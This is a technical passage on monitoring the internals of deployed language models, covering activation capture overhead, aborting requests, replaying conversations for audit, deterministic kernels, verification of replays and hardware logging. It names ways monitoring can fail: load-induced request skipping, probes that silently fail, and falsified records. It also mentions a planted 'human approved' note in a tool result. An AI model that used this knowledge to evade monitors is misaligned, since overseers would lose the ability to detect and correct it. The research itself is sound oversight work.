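Llama 405B therefore performs about 197,000 operations for every byte of residual stream. Even in prefill, a Rubin running at its peak 16-bit speed could generate only 20 GB/s of residual stream. With 8-bit arithmetic, the limit rises to about 90 GB/s, which still fits on the PCIe link if nothing else is using it. Decode produces far less, because the arithmetic units are idle for most of each step.

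Wider models are thus easier to monitor, relative to the computing they need, than narrow mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, but uses only about 3 billion weights per token. At peak 16-bit speed, it would generate about 131 GB/s of activations on one Rubin, enough to fill the PCIe link. Servers don't run at peak all the time, but the link could still limit monitoring of a model like this.

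Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a large capture job that stayed far below these limits. To train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, Goodfire collected activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens. These took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so it produced only about 0.15 GB/s of compressed data. Ten such servers could finish in six hours, while a naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. Goodfire achieved this speedup by modifying an inference engine so that a separate thread moved the activations while the model kept running. It left out support for CUDA graphs because it only needed prefill, where they matter less.

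### What DMI-Lib measured

The most detailed measurements come from *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's library, DMI-Lib, can copy almost any activation to the host while leaving the engine's optimizations on. Its main component is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the program fills in order and reuses from the start once the old contents have been copied out.

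A capture works as follows:

1. The developer inserts a capture point into the model's code. It runs as a GPU program, so the engine can record it in a CUDA graph.
2. When the model reaches that point, the program copies the activation into the ring buffer in GPU memory. The model carries on without waiting for the host.
3. The GPU writes a short note with the activation's location and size into a second ring buffer, which sits in host memory so that the host can check it cheaply.
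4. A thread on the host watches for these notes and copies the activations over PCIe in batches.
5. Other threads match each activation to its request and token positions, which the engine knew before the step began, and send the result to a database.

On a server with several GPUs, each GPU has its own buffers and labels its own data, so the chips never need to coordinate the capture.

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, using Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B and two collections of real chatbot conversations. In offline tests, they ran 500 requests in Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running open models. DMI-Lib added 1.0–3.3% to the running time when it captured the residual stream at every layer, along with the final outputs. The best alternative, a hand-written generation loop, added 29% on average, and NNsight added 39%. With seven capture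 points per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8%, compared with an average of 47% for PyTorch hooks and 62% for NNsight.

The online serving tests used vLLM and sent between 1 and 256 requests per second. DMI-Lib added about 6% overhead on average under moderate load. The debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own inference engine, roughly doubled the time per token even at one request per second. The original vLLM Hook made each token take five to eight times as long, because it copied activations synchronously and prevented the engine from using CUDA graphs. That result is now out of date, because Ko and colleagues' new version captures activations inside CUDA graphs by default. They describe its overhead in decode as small but do not give a figure.

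Yu and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without the ring buffer to find the source of the added time. Without the buffer, DMI-Lib falls back on Python-style hooks. The table shows how much time each method adds to a single step.

| Capture method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| DMI-Lib without the ring buffer | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Hugging Face's built-in extraction | 106.2% | 11.3% |
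| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

The hardware was the same throughout, so software caused the increase in decode overhead from 5% with the ring buffer to 64% with the hooks. Nearly 95% of the hooks' overhead was extra computation time, because they stopped the engine from replaying its graphs. Better software reduced the overhead by more than 58 percentage points. An infinitely fast link could have removed at most about 3.4 more, since only about two-thirds of the ring buffer's 5% overhead was transfer time.

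The link becomes the limit when the software captures too much data. Yu and colleagues tested this with prefill alone, which produces activations fastest. Capturing at a small set of points added 13–32% to the running time. Capturing at all 325, including the full attention patterns, added 575–726%, compared with 807% for PyTorch hooks. This test had to use a slower attention program, since fused kernels never store those patterns. A larger ring buffer only postponed the slowdown, because a buffer of any size eventually fills up if the GPU produces data faster than PCIe can carry it.

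Operators can reduce the load by turning off capture points or recording fewer requests. In one overloaded run, skipping some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. A sample may be enough for research, but a safety monitor that skips requests when the server is busy is much weaker, especially since an attacker could create the load. DMI-Lib can prioritize requests that match a pattern, but the operator has to know in advance which ones matter.

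These tests used models of up to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the models that companies most need to oversee. The width rule suggests that larger dense models would put less strain on the link. The overhead also stayed low, between 1.7% and 3.3%, when Qwen3-14B was split over several GPUs. Nobody has published the same test on a trillion-weight model serving live users with every layer captured.

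Capturing activations can also change them slightly. If a capture point sits between two steps that the compiler would have merged, the GPU has to write the intermediate result to memory, which may round it differently. Yu and colleagues found that capturing queries or keys at 16-bit precision changed the model's output numbers slightly, while capturing the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical. An auditor who needs to reproduce an answer exactly would have to know which capture points were on.

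### Stopping a request in time

A monitor that blocks harmful answers has to finish before the user sees them, while one that only keeps records can receive its data later. Khatri found that in vLLM, an abort takes effect at the next scheduling step at the earliest. The engine has already committed to the current step, so the model generates at least one more token, and sometimes a few more under heavy load. If the engine runs in a separate process from the probe's controller, the controller has to fetch activations after each step, which can add another step of delay.

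If the engine waits for the probe, a slow probe on one request delays every user in the batch, because they all share each step. Khatri recommends against such waits on busy servers. Asynchronous probes avoid the wait but can miss many activations. In one test, generation continued at full speed, but a deliberately slow probe processed only about half of the activations. When Khatri set the queue to keep them all, throughput fell by 53%.

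Khatri measured Undercurrent's overhead only on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop's CPU. The differences were too small to separate from noise. Eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. On a fast GPU, the same 1.28 milliseconds would be a much larger share of the step, about 18% of the 7.3-millisecond minimum for Llama 3 70B on a Rubin, before counting the time to copy activations to the host. Undercurrent also requires vLLM to run without CUDA graphs, which may well slow inference more than the probes do. Khatri says that GPU overhead remains unmeasured and describes the vLLM support as experimental.

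An extra token does little harm if the server hasn't sent it. LMSM holds back the whole response until generation ends, then releases either the response or a fixed refusal. This closes the gap completely, but users no longer see the answer appear word by word, and they may wait a long time with reasoning models. A server could instead release text in short, checked segments, which LMSM's design allows but its current version doesn't do.

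LMSM also guards against probes that silently fail to run. Each capture writes the current step number next to the activations, and the GPU compares it with the expected number. If they differ, the server refuses the request. Zhang and colleagues disabled the capture after start-up in 384 tests, and the server refused every time. Operators who want to prove that monitoring took place will need a check like this, because otherwise the absence of an alarm could mean either that the probe found nothing or that it never ran.

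### Which hardware would help

The most efficient way to handle activations is to run the probe on the GPU, so that only its score has to leave the chip. A score is a few bytes, compared with 4.1 MB for the full residual stream. LMSM computes its probes and selected SAE features on the GPU, and kept at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput in tests on an H100. The other integration methods that Zhang and colleagues tested kept between 17% and 85%. Blum and colleagues ran six monitoring and steering programs at once on two A100s and lost 9.7%. Neither system needed special hardware. LMSM doesn't yet support tensor parallelism, so it can't protect a model that has to be split across chips. It also doesn't work with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together.

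Speculative decoding has given engine developers a commercial reason to make activations accessible. The best draft models take some of the main model's activations as input, so training them requires large collections of activations. vLLM now has a built-in way to extract activations, and Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the team built it for this purpose. The engine treats the activations as if they were a draft model's KV cache, so its existing memory management handles them, but this leaves less memory for the ordinary KV cache, according to IBM's *vLLM.hook* page. The feature's first version saves only the prompt's activations and makes the engine wait while it writes them to disk, which is fine for collecting training data but poorly suited to live monitoring.

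Faster host links would help research more than routine monitoring. PCIe already has more than enough bandwidth for one residual-stream vector per layer on a large dense model. A researcher who wants seven activations per layer at full prefill speed could need roughly 140 GB/s per chip for Llama 405B, slightly more than Rubin's PCIe connection can carry. NVLink-C2C would handle that easily. But an operator who wanted to keep all the data would soon be limited by storage, since even 41 GB/s adds up to 3.6 petabytes a day.

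Extra memory for staging has a narrower use. A 2 GB ring buffer, the size Yu and colleagues used in their memory test, takes up 0.7% of a Rubin's HBM. With three chips each producing 14 GB/s, it could absorb a pause of about 0.15 seconds. In that test, the buffer reduced the largest batch that fitted on an H100 from 124 requests to 116. Keeping activations on the chip for longer quickly becomes impractical. With Llama 405B, the residual stream for one 4,096-token conversation takes up 17 GB, eight times as much as the conversation's KV cache.

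Memory matters more for the monitors, and software can help here too. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs serving Llama 3.1 70B. When an operator turns the SAEs off, OrigaMI returns their memory to the KV cache without restarting the server. In the test, this let the server handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35. An operator could therefore keep large SAEs ready for an investigation and run only lightweight probes the rest of the time. With more HBM, an operator could run the SAEs without serving fewer requests, but chip buyers would probably use much of the extra memory to serve more users.

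A small processor near the memory could read activations without using the main arithmetic units or the host link. For ordinary probes, this would save very little. Reading the full residual stream at 10,000 tokens per second takes about 0.2% of one Rubin's HBM bandwidth, and the previous section showed that the arithmetic is negligible. A better reason to build a separate processor is that it could keep reading activations even if someone removed the probe from the serving software. It would still need a map of which memory addresses hold which layer's activations, and for which user. At present only the inference engine has that map, which changes at every step. The processor would have to rely on the engine's map or have some way to check it, so the hardware alone would not make the monitoring independent.

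### Chips other than GPUs

DMI-Lib, OrigaMI and LMSM all depend on NVIDIA's software, but developers can also access activations on chips other than GPUs. Google's researchers trained their Gemini probes on TPUs. In principle, any programmable accelerator can copy out an activation if its compiler lets the developer mark that value as an output.

Wafer-scale chips, such as those made by Cerebras, are built from an entire silicon wafer and keep much more data in on-chip memory (SRAM). *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), which proposes streaming a model's weights to accelerators over optical fibre, gives the Cerebras architecture as an example of activation-stationary execution, where the activations stay in place while the weights flow past them. This could suit on-chip probes well, since a probe's weights could arrive in the same stream as the model's. Exporting the activations may be harder, because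 they may never pass through a main memory that a separate tool can read, so the chip's own program would have to send them out.

The same applies to other SRAM-based designs that pass activations directly from one part of the chip to the next. If the compiler plans every movement of data in advance, adding a capture point requires recompiling the model, and the extra traffic may slow the rest of the schedule. Customers who use such chips only through the maker's cloud service can't make that change themselves. It is unclear how much access the makers of wafer-scale and SRAM-based chips give their customers, or how much overhead a probe adds on them.

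Activations are hardest to move off chips that have a model's weights built permanently into their circuits. A text monitor can still read the model's inputs and outputs, but reading the residual stream requires a physical path from the layers to an output or to a programmable unit on the chip, and no software update can add one later. The path could have low bandwidth, since reading one layer at 10,000 tokens per second takes only 0.33 GB/s for a model the size of Llama 405B. But the designers would have to choose the layers before the chip is manufactured, and a probe developed afterwards might need a different layer.

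## Replaying a conversation instead of recording activations

An operator can often avoid exporting activations by saving the conversation and recomputing the activations later. A transformer's activations follow from its weights and input tokens, so running a saved transcript through the same model again (a replay) regenerates them. A token's ID fits in 4 bytes, while the token's full residual stream in Llama 405B takes 4.1 MB. A service that handles 10,000 tokens per second would store about 3.5 GB a day instead of 3.6 petabytes.

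The record has to include everything the model read, such as the system prompt, uploaded files and the results of tool calls. It also has to identify the exact version of the weights, and the operator has to keep a copy of those weights. Storing token IDs is safer than storing plain text because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. *T1* (2026), which describes training AI agents that work in a terminal, keeps the tokens the model originally sampled and uses them for training instead of a re-tokenized copy.

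In a replay, the model processes the whole transcript in one prefill pass, including the tokens it first generated one at a time. Each token takes the same arithmetic as before, so replaying 1% of conversations adds roughly 1% to total arithmetic. It adds less than 1% to machine time, because prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). Replaying a 4,096-token conversation with Llama 405B would take three Rubin chips about 0.3 seconds at peak speed. No user is waiting, so the operator can run replays when demand is low.

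Replay also lets investigators decide afterwards which layers to examine, whereas a live recording contains only what the operator chose to capture. A probe invented next year can run on replays of this year's transcripts.

But replay takes away the main advantage of probes, which is that they need little extra compute. On replayed traffic, even a linear probe needs a full pass through Llama 405B, about 50 times the arithmetic of an 8-billion-weight text monitor. Replaying all traffic just to run a linear probe would make little sense, so replay is better suited to random samples and to conversations already flagged by a user or a monitor that uses less compute. A random 1% sample can show how common a problem is, but it will miss 99% of isolated incidents.

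### Whether monitors need the original run

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much a monitor loses when it reads activations from a slightly different run. Their monitor is a set of small trainable additions to the model's own weight matrices. For a weight matrix W, the model computes

h′ = (W + m·(α/R)·BA)h,

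where A and B are small trained matrices, R is their rank (1 in the main experiments) and α is a scaling constant. The switch m is 0 during the conversation and 1 afterwards, so the monitor never affects the answer it is judging. Once the conversation ends, the software appends a yes-or-no question, and the adapted model answers it by reading the conversation's KV cache.

The monitor has to predict whether outside influence changed the model's answer. In the sycophancy task, the user hints at an answer, and the model then judges whether the person who wrote a forum post was in the wrong. In the agent task, the model decides whether to accept a code change, and the tool result includes a planted note that a human has already approved it. The researchers ran each case with and without the influence and counted it as positive if the model gave the suggested answer only with the influence. They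 turned off written reasoning, so the monitor had no explanation to read.

They then trained separate monitors on the original context and on three altered versions of it:

- **Paraphrased:** another model rewords the input, and in the agent task the tool result also changes format.
- **Serialized:** the text stays the same, but the whole conversation sits inside a single user message.
- **System prompted:** the conversation stays the same, but a new system prompt describes it as a replay.

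Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The logit-margin row uses only the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two possible answers in the original run, and the untrained row gives the result of asking the model itself.

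| Monitor | Sycophancy: Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Agent: Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
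| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The original context beat the best altered one by 0.004 to 0.014. The advantage was consistent over five training runs except for Gemma 4 12B on sycophancy, where it could be due to chance. The agent task covers only two models because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly every code change. Paraphrasing reduced performance much more on sycophancy, by 0.07 to 0.10, so a summary of a conversation is a poor substitute for its exact words.

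Access to the original context helped more when paraphrasing changed the model's answer without the hint, which happened in about 15% of the sycophancy data. Every method did worse on these cases than on the others, and the logit margin's score dropped by as much as 0.275. Monitors trained on the original context still did best for all four models. For Qwen3-14B, original access also helped monitors predict whether a hint would change the answer before the model had seen the hint.

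The "original" monitors were also trained on replays, since Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt each KV cache by running the recorded tokens through the model again. None of these gaps therefore measures the loss from an exact replay. However, they also trained Qwen3-14B monitors on live caches and got nearly identical results over five runs, which is good evidence that a monitor doesn't need the live run.

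The comparison was an easy test for replay, though. The researchers used the same software versions and processed one conversation at a time in both the live run and the replay. The model's answer was a single token, so prefill had produced almost the whole cache in the live run too. A long answer from a busy server would be a harder test, and nobody seems to have published such a test for this kind of monitor.

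### Whether monitors need activations at all

All the trained monitors in that experiment read activations. The results therefore show that an operator can discard the activations and recompute them, but they don't show that a text monitor would do as well.

Oldfield and colleagues summarize several other studies that compared activations with text. Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) found that text-only methods did as well on tests of factual recall as tools that describe activations in words. Another 2026 paper led by Karvonen found that access to activations gave no advantage in predicting a model's behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues (2026) predicted fairly well whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations on a description of just the question's nouns and entities. However, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models can learn to explain their own activations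 better than other models can explain them.

These results weaken the general claim that activations reveal what text can't. But many of the tests involve information that a good reader could infer from the text, and oversight is most valuable when the text is misleading or incomplete. Oldfield and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a random vector, with a plus or minus sign, to Qwen3-14B's residual stream. The text gave no clue to the sign, yet monitors learned to detect it. A replay from the transcript alone would miss this vector, so an operator who steers a model this way has to record the vector too. In Anthropic's tests, a probe and a text classifier worked better together than either did alone. Activations probably add something, but the measured gains so far are modest.

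### Why a replay may not match exactly

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

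The order of addition often depends on how many users the server is handling. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU program that adds four numbers for each token. With one token in the batch, the program splits the work between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four tokens, each processor has enough to do, so it adds all four of a token's numbers in order, ((a + b) + c) + d. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that this variation is the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt, and that CPUs and TPUs have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025).

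The effect on free-running models can be large. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the server's load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers. Small errors build up because one different token changes everything the model writes after it. A replay avoids this by feeding the model the recorded tokens instead of the ones it would choose the second time.

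Replayed activations still differ slightly from the originals. Xin and colleagues report that when training software recomputes a model's answers, only 1.0–47.7% of token probabilities match bit for bit. This is partly because a replay processes all the decoded tokens as prefill, which groups additions differently than decode does. The differences are usually tiny, however. Karvonen and colleagues recomputed answers with the same random seed and got the same token more than 98% of the time.

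Changing the software can matter more. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that upgrading NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal states by 1–5%. That could change the result of a probe whose score was close to its threshold.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a rounding error into a larger change. A router in each layer scores the experts (separate blocks of weights) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one gets the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by generating answers with Qwen3-30B-A3B in one engine and recomputing them in another. About 10% of routing decisions changed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert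 in at least one layer.

Operators can record the routes and force the replay to follow them. When Ma and colleagues did this during training, it halved the gap between the two engines' token probabilities, bringing it close to the gap for a model without experts, and slowed training by 3.45%. The training software described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) has the same feature and stores one 32-bit integer per layer for each expert a token uses. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and uses 8 experts per token, that is about 1.5 KB per token. This is far more than the text takes up but less than 1% of the full residual stream.

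Matching token probabilities do not always show that a replay used the same experts as the original conversation. *Router Drift Control* (2026) proves that two different expert routes can produce identical probabilities, though its construction requires special conditions. An investigator who cares about which experts were active should save the routes.

Chips also differ from one generation to the next. Badash and colleagues worked out the order in which NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add numbers by feeding them inputs that cancel or round differently depending on that order. For 16-bit inputs, the Ampere generation adds the running total and eight products, rounds, and then adds eight more. The newer Hopper generation adds all sixteen products at once and keeps one more bit of precision. The same model on the same tokens can therefore give slightly different activations on an A100 (Ampere) and an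 H100 (Hopper), even with identical software.

### Making replays exact

An operator who wants bit-for-bit matches can make each request's arithmetic independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published GPU programs, called batch-invariant kernels, that always add numbers in the same order. The engines vLLM and SGLang have since adopted this approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. But a fixed order can't be the fastest for every batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single deterministic request to a batch cut throughput by 56%, because every other request also had to use the slower kernels. Its method runs the fast kernels, checks the result and recomputes any tokens that differ, so the overhead depends on how many requests need determinism.

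Newer systems keep most of the fast kernels. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt alone and pads every decode step to the same batch size, so the engine always uses the same order. Xin and colleagues' Detent finds the few settings through which the batch affects kernel choice and fixes them in advance. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on reproducible AI systems, collects some of the earlier overhead figures.

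| Method | Reported cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab kernels | about 20% lower throughput | Cankaya |
| Thinking Machines Lab kernels | about 61.5% overhead | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
| The same kernels in SGLang | about 34% overhead | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
| Batch-invariant kernels | up to 74% lower throughput | Zhao and colleagues |
| CoRun | 32.6 ms per decode step (standard: 19.4; batch-invariant: 88.4) | Zhao and colleagues |
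| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67–10.3 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |

The figures vary partly because the tests used different models and loads, and the first two rows give different figures for the same kernels. But Xin and colleagues compared Detent with the engines' own deterministic modes on the same H100 GPUs, so most of the extra time in those modes comes from software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese AI company, describes batch-invariant kernels for a frontier-scale model and calls their overhead minimal. All these methods are for text models, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no equivalent evaluated on text-to-image models.

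With Detent, training software that used the same kernels and settings as the server also recomputed token probabilities that matched the server's bit for bit. The training software reads each answer in one pass, as a replay does, so an operator could get an exact match and still benefit from the speed of prefill.

Sometimes the fix is even simpler. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeated runs on an NVIDIA GH200 matched at only 30% of positions. It traces the mismatches to one attention routine. With that routine turned off, every position matched and decoding was no slower.

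Cankaya takes a different approach, which is to leave the engine alone and record the conditions it ran under. In Cankaya's tests, unmodified engines gave identical results each time if five things stayed the same:

1. the chip model;
2. the exact weights, including their number format;
3. the way the model was split across chips;
4. the software versions;
5. the batch size at each step.

Of the conditions that need recording, only the batch size changes during normal operation, and logging it takes one integer per step. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in one step, the log also needs the length of each sequence. Replay was not exact for some models with compressed integer weights, because their kernels let parallel results arrive in random order. Recording the conditions adds almost no overhead for the operator, but the auditor has to recreate each decode step at its original batch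 size, which is slower than a single prefill pass.

### Checking that the record is genuine

A replay can mislead an auditor if the company edits the conversation or runs it through a different model from the one it served. Cryptographic proofs could in principle rule out both, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model, on top of 986 seconds of preparation. Recomputing a sample of the work takes much less computation.

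Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest. An auditor who uses the same random seed gets the same noise, so the auditor's choice should nearly always match the recorded token. When it doesn't, the auditor measures how far the recorded token's score falls below the highest score, and averages this gap over many tokens. The test needed no more than 300 tokens to detect a model that had been secretly compressed to 4-bit weights. Smaller changes were harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the operator and the auditor used different chips.

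A variant of DiFR compares activations. The server multiplies an activation vector by a random matrix to get a short fingerprint, and the auditor does the same during the replay. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. In the hardest test, where the server and auditor used different chips, the fingerprints took 7.25 bytes per token, so an operator could save them alongside the token IDs and confirm later that a replay had recovered nearly the right activations. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest operator could write a transcript by hand and run it through the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes saving the states between blocks of layers and giving the customer a hash (a short code computed from the data) of each, so that the customer can have one block recomputed without repeating the whole run.

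The operator also shouldn't control which conversations the auditor checks. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a shared computing network that uses a public random number to select jobs for audit. The number becomes known only after the deadline for logging jobs, and anyone can repeat the selection. The audit rules set how long the operator must keep the evidence.

The sample can be small. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k of them finds at least one with probability

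1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 0.1% false records, Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. This number does not grow with the size of the service.

Auditors may not need the same chips to replay a conversation. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU and reproduced the activations of Qwen3-4B exactly, including all 71 million numbers checked in an attention block. Badash and colleagues also reproduced GPU matrix multiplication exactly on a CPU, but not yet attention or whole models.

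Speed is a bigger problem than accuracy when CPUs imitate GPUs. Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could recompute 3,200 conversations a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and that imitating the GPU would take at least ten times as much computation. That may be optimistic, because Badash and colleagues needed 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the same daily sample would take more than 15,000 such computers. Their code is an unoptimized baseline, so the true requirement is probably between these two estimates. For now, auditors who need to check more than a few conversations should use matching GPUs and keep CPU imitation for disputes.

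### What replay can't do

An investigator can use replay to learn why an agent deleted a database or sent an email, but only after it has happened. The operator still needs probes or text monitors on live traffic to catch such actions in time to stop them.

Replay also fails when the text is gone, and some services delete conversations quickly or never store them. It fails too if a company discards the old model version, or if an agent's tools returned data that nobody saved.

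### The hardware feature that replay favours

For most investigations, an ordinary replay with small rounding differences is good enough, and it works on existing chips. Exact replay would benefit much more from documented arithmetic than from faster links or extra memory. Badash and colleagues had to work out by experiment how Tensor Cores add and round. Cankaya had to run one of the GPU's built-in functions on every possible 32-bit input and save the results in a 4 GB table. A chipmaker could publish both pieces of information without changing the chip.

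The documentation would also have to cover software. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, selects a kernel based on the shape of the matrices, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the selection. For short sequences on Hopper GPUs, it sometimes uses proprietary kernels whose order of additions Cankaya could not reproduce.

However, regulators may not want every server to use batch-invariant kernels. With ordinary kernels, the rounding errors depend on the batch size, so an auditor could use them to discover that a company had processed requests it didn't report. Batch-invariant kernels remove that evidence. Cankaya suggests that a verification agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the parties want to check.

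## Logs and measurements taken by the hardware

An auditor who replays a conversation needs a reason to believe the operator recorded it honestly. One option is for the hardware to keep its own record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists five kinds of data the hardware could use. The paper's design, flexHEG, seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a small, auditable "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's use against agreed rules.

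| Data source | What it can show | How an operator could falsify it | What it contains about the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Weights, architecture, progress of training | Swap in other weights before a reading, or alter the data on its way to the reader | Weights, KV cache and some activations |
| Instructions sent to the chip | Which programs ran, and in what order | Tamper with the chip, or with the software that reports the programs | Whether a probe ran, but not what it found |
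| Network traffic | Which chips worked together, and how much data they exchanged | Difficult if the recorder sits on the only path | Activations, if the model is split across that link |
| Performance counters | Amount of arithmetic, memory use, link use | Invent readings in software, or replay old ones | Almost nothing |
| Power draw | Type of work | Change the wiring, or reshape the work itself | Almost nothing |

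Most of these sources show how much computing took place, where, and with which program. Interpretability researchers want to know what the model is computing and why it gives a particular answer. Suppose a company has two models with the same architecture, one honest and one trained to deceive its users. Both run the same programs on matrices of the same size, so their counters, instruction logs and power draw would look almost the same. The models differ in the values of their weights and activations, which appear only in memory and sometimes in network traffic. Even someone who has those values needs an interpretability method to make sense of them.

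### Snapshots of memory

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using memory contents to check whether anyone has broken agreed rules on large training runs. The system would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip and copies the weights to the operator's storage. The timing has to be random, because otherwise the operator could swap in fake weights just before each copy.
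2. The firmware computes a hash of the weights and either stores it on the chip or sends a signed copy to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes, and check that the transcripts really lead to those weights.

Each chip in a large run holds only a slice of the model, but a slice contains millions of numbers or more. Shavit thinks an operator would plausibly find it very hard to invent a different training run that produced exactly the same slice.

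An inspection succeeds if the chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and has taken a snapshot of it. If a fraction q of the operator's chips took part, each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and inspections happen every t days, then k inspections find at least one such snapshot with probability

1 − (1 − q(1 − e^(−ft)))ᵏ.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of about 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy 314 of an operator's 100,000 H100s for a year. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, inspectors would need to check about 770 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching it. They would need only 60 checks for the same chance of catching a run 13 times as large.

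Snapshots could slow training more than this schedule suggests, because the chips in a run work in step and one paused chip can hold up the rest. If 100,000 chips worked on a single run, one of them would take a snapshot every 8.6 seconds on average. If each chip had to send all 288 GB of a Rubin's memory over PCIe before resuming, the run would be paused about a quarter of the time. Saving only the weights, or letting the chip resume while the copy finishes, would shorten the pauses.

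Shavit presents this as a design with open problems. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these apart from training, so inspectors would have to exempt some chips. Transcripts are also hard to check, because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original and probably wouldn't reproduce the weights exactly.

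Snapshots would help oversight mainly by linking a running chip to a stored set of weights. Shavit suggests that inspectors could check models that are serving users in a similar way. An auditor who replayed a conversation would then have evidence that the replayed model is the one the company served, and could run probes or SAEs on it. The auditor could not learn how the model behaves from the hash alone. A snapshot of all memory would also capture the KV caches, which partly record what the model was computing at that moment, but it could expose users' conversations to whoever opened it.

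### Instruction logs and compute graphs

In Petrie and Aarne's simplest logging option, the hardware stores hashes of memory snapshots, perhaps with a list of the kernels it ran. During an audit, the developer supplies the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The developer could keep these records private unless an incident made them necessary, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or regulators could receive them after a delay. Reading them would take skilled engineers a lot of time and could expose trade secrets.

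Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on a more automated option, the compute graph, which maps every operation in a job and shows which data went into and came out of each one. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result to check the declaration. With vectors the size of Llama 405B's, recomputing one entry of a matrix multiplication takes about 33,000 operations, so each spot check would take little compute. The guarantee processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, although Petrie and Aarne say less could work.

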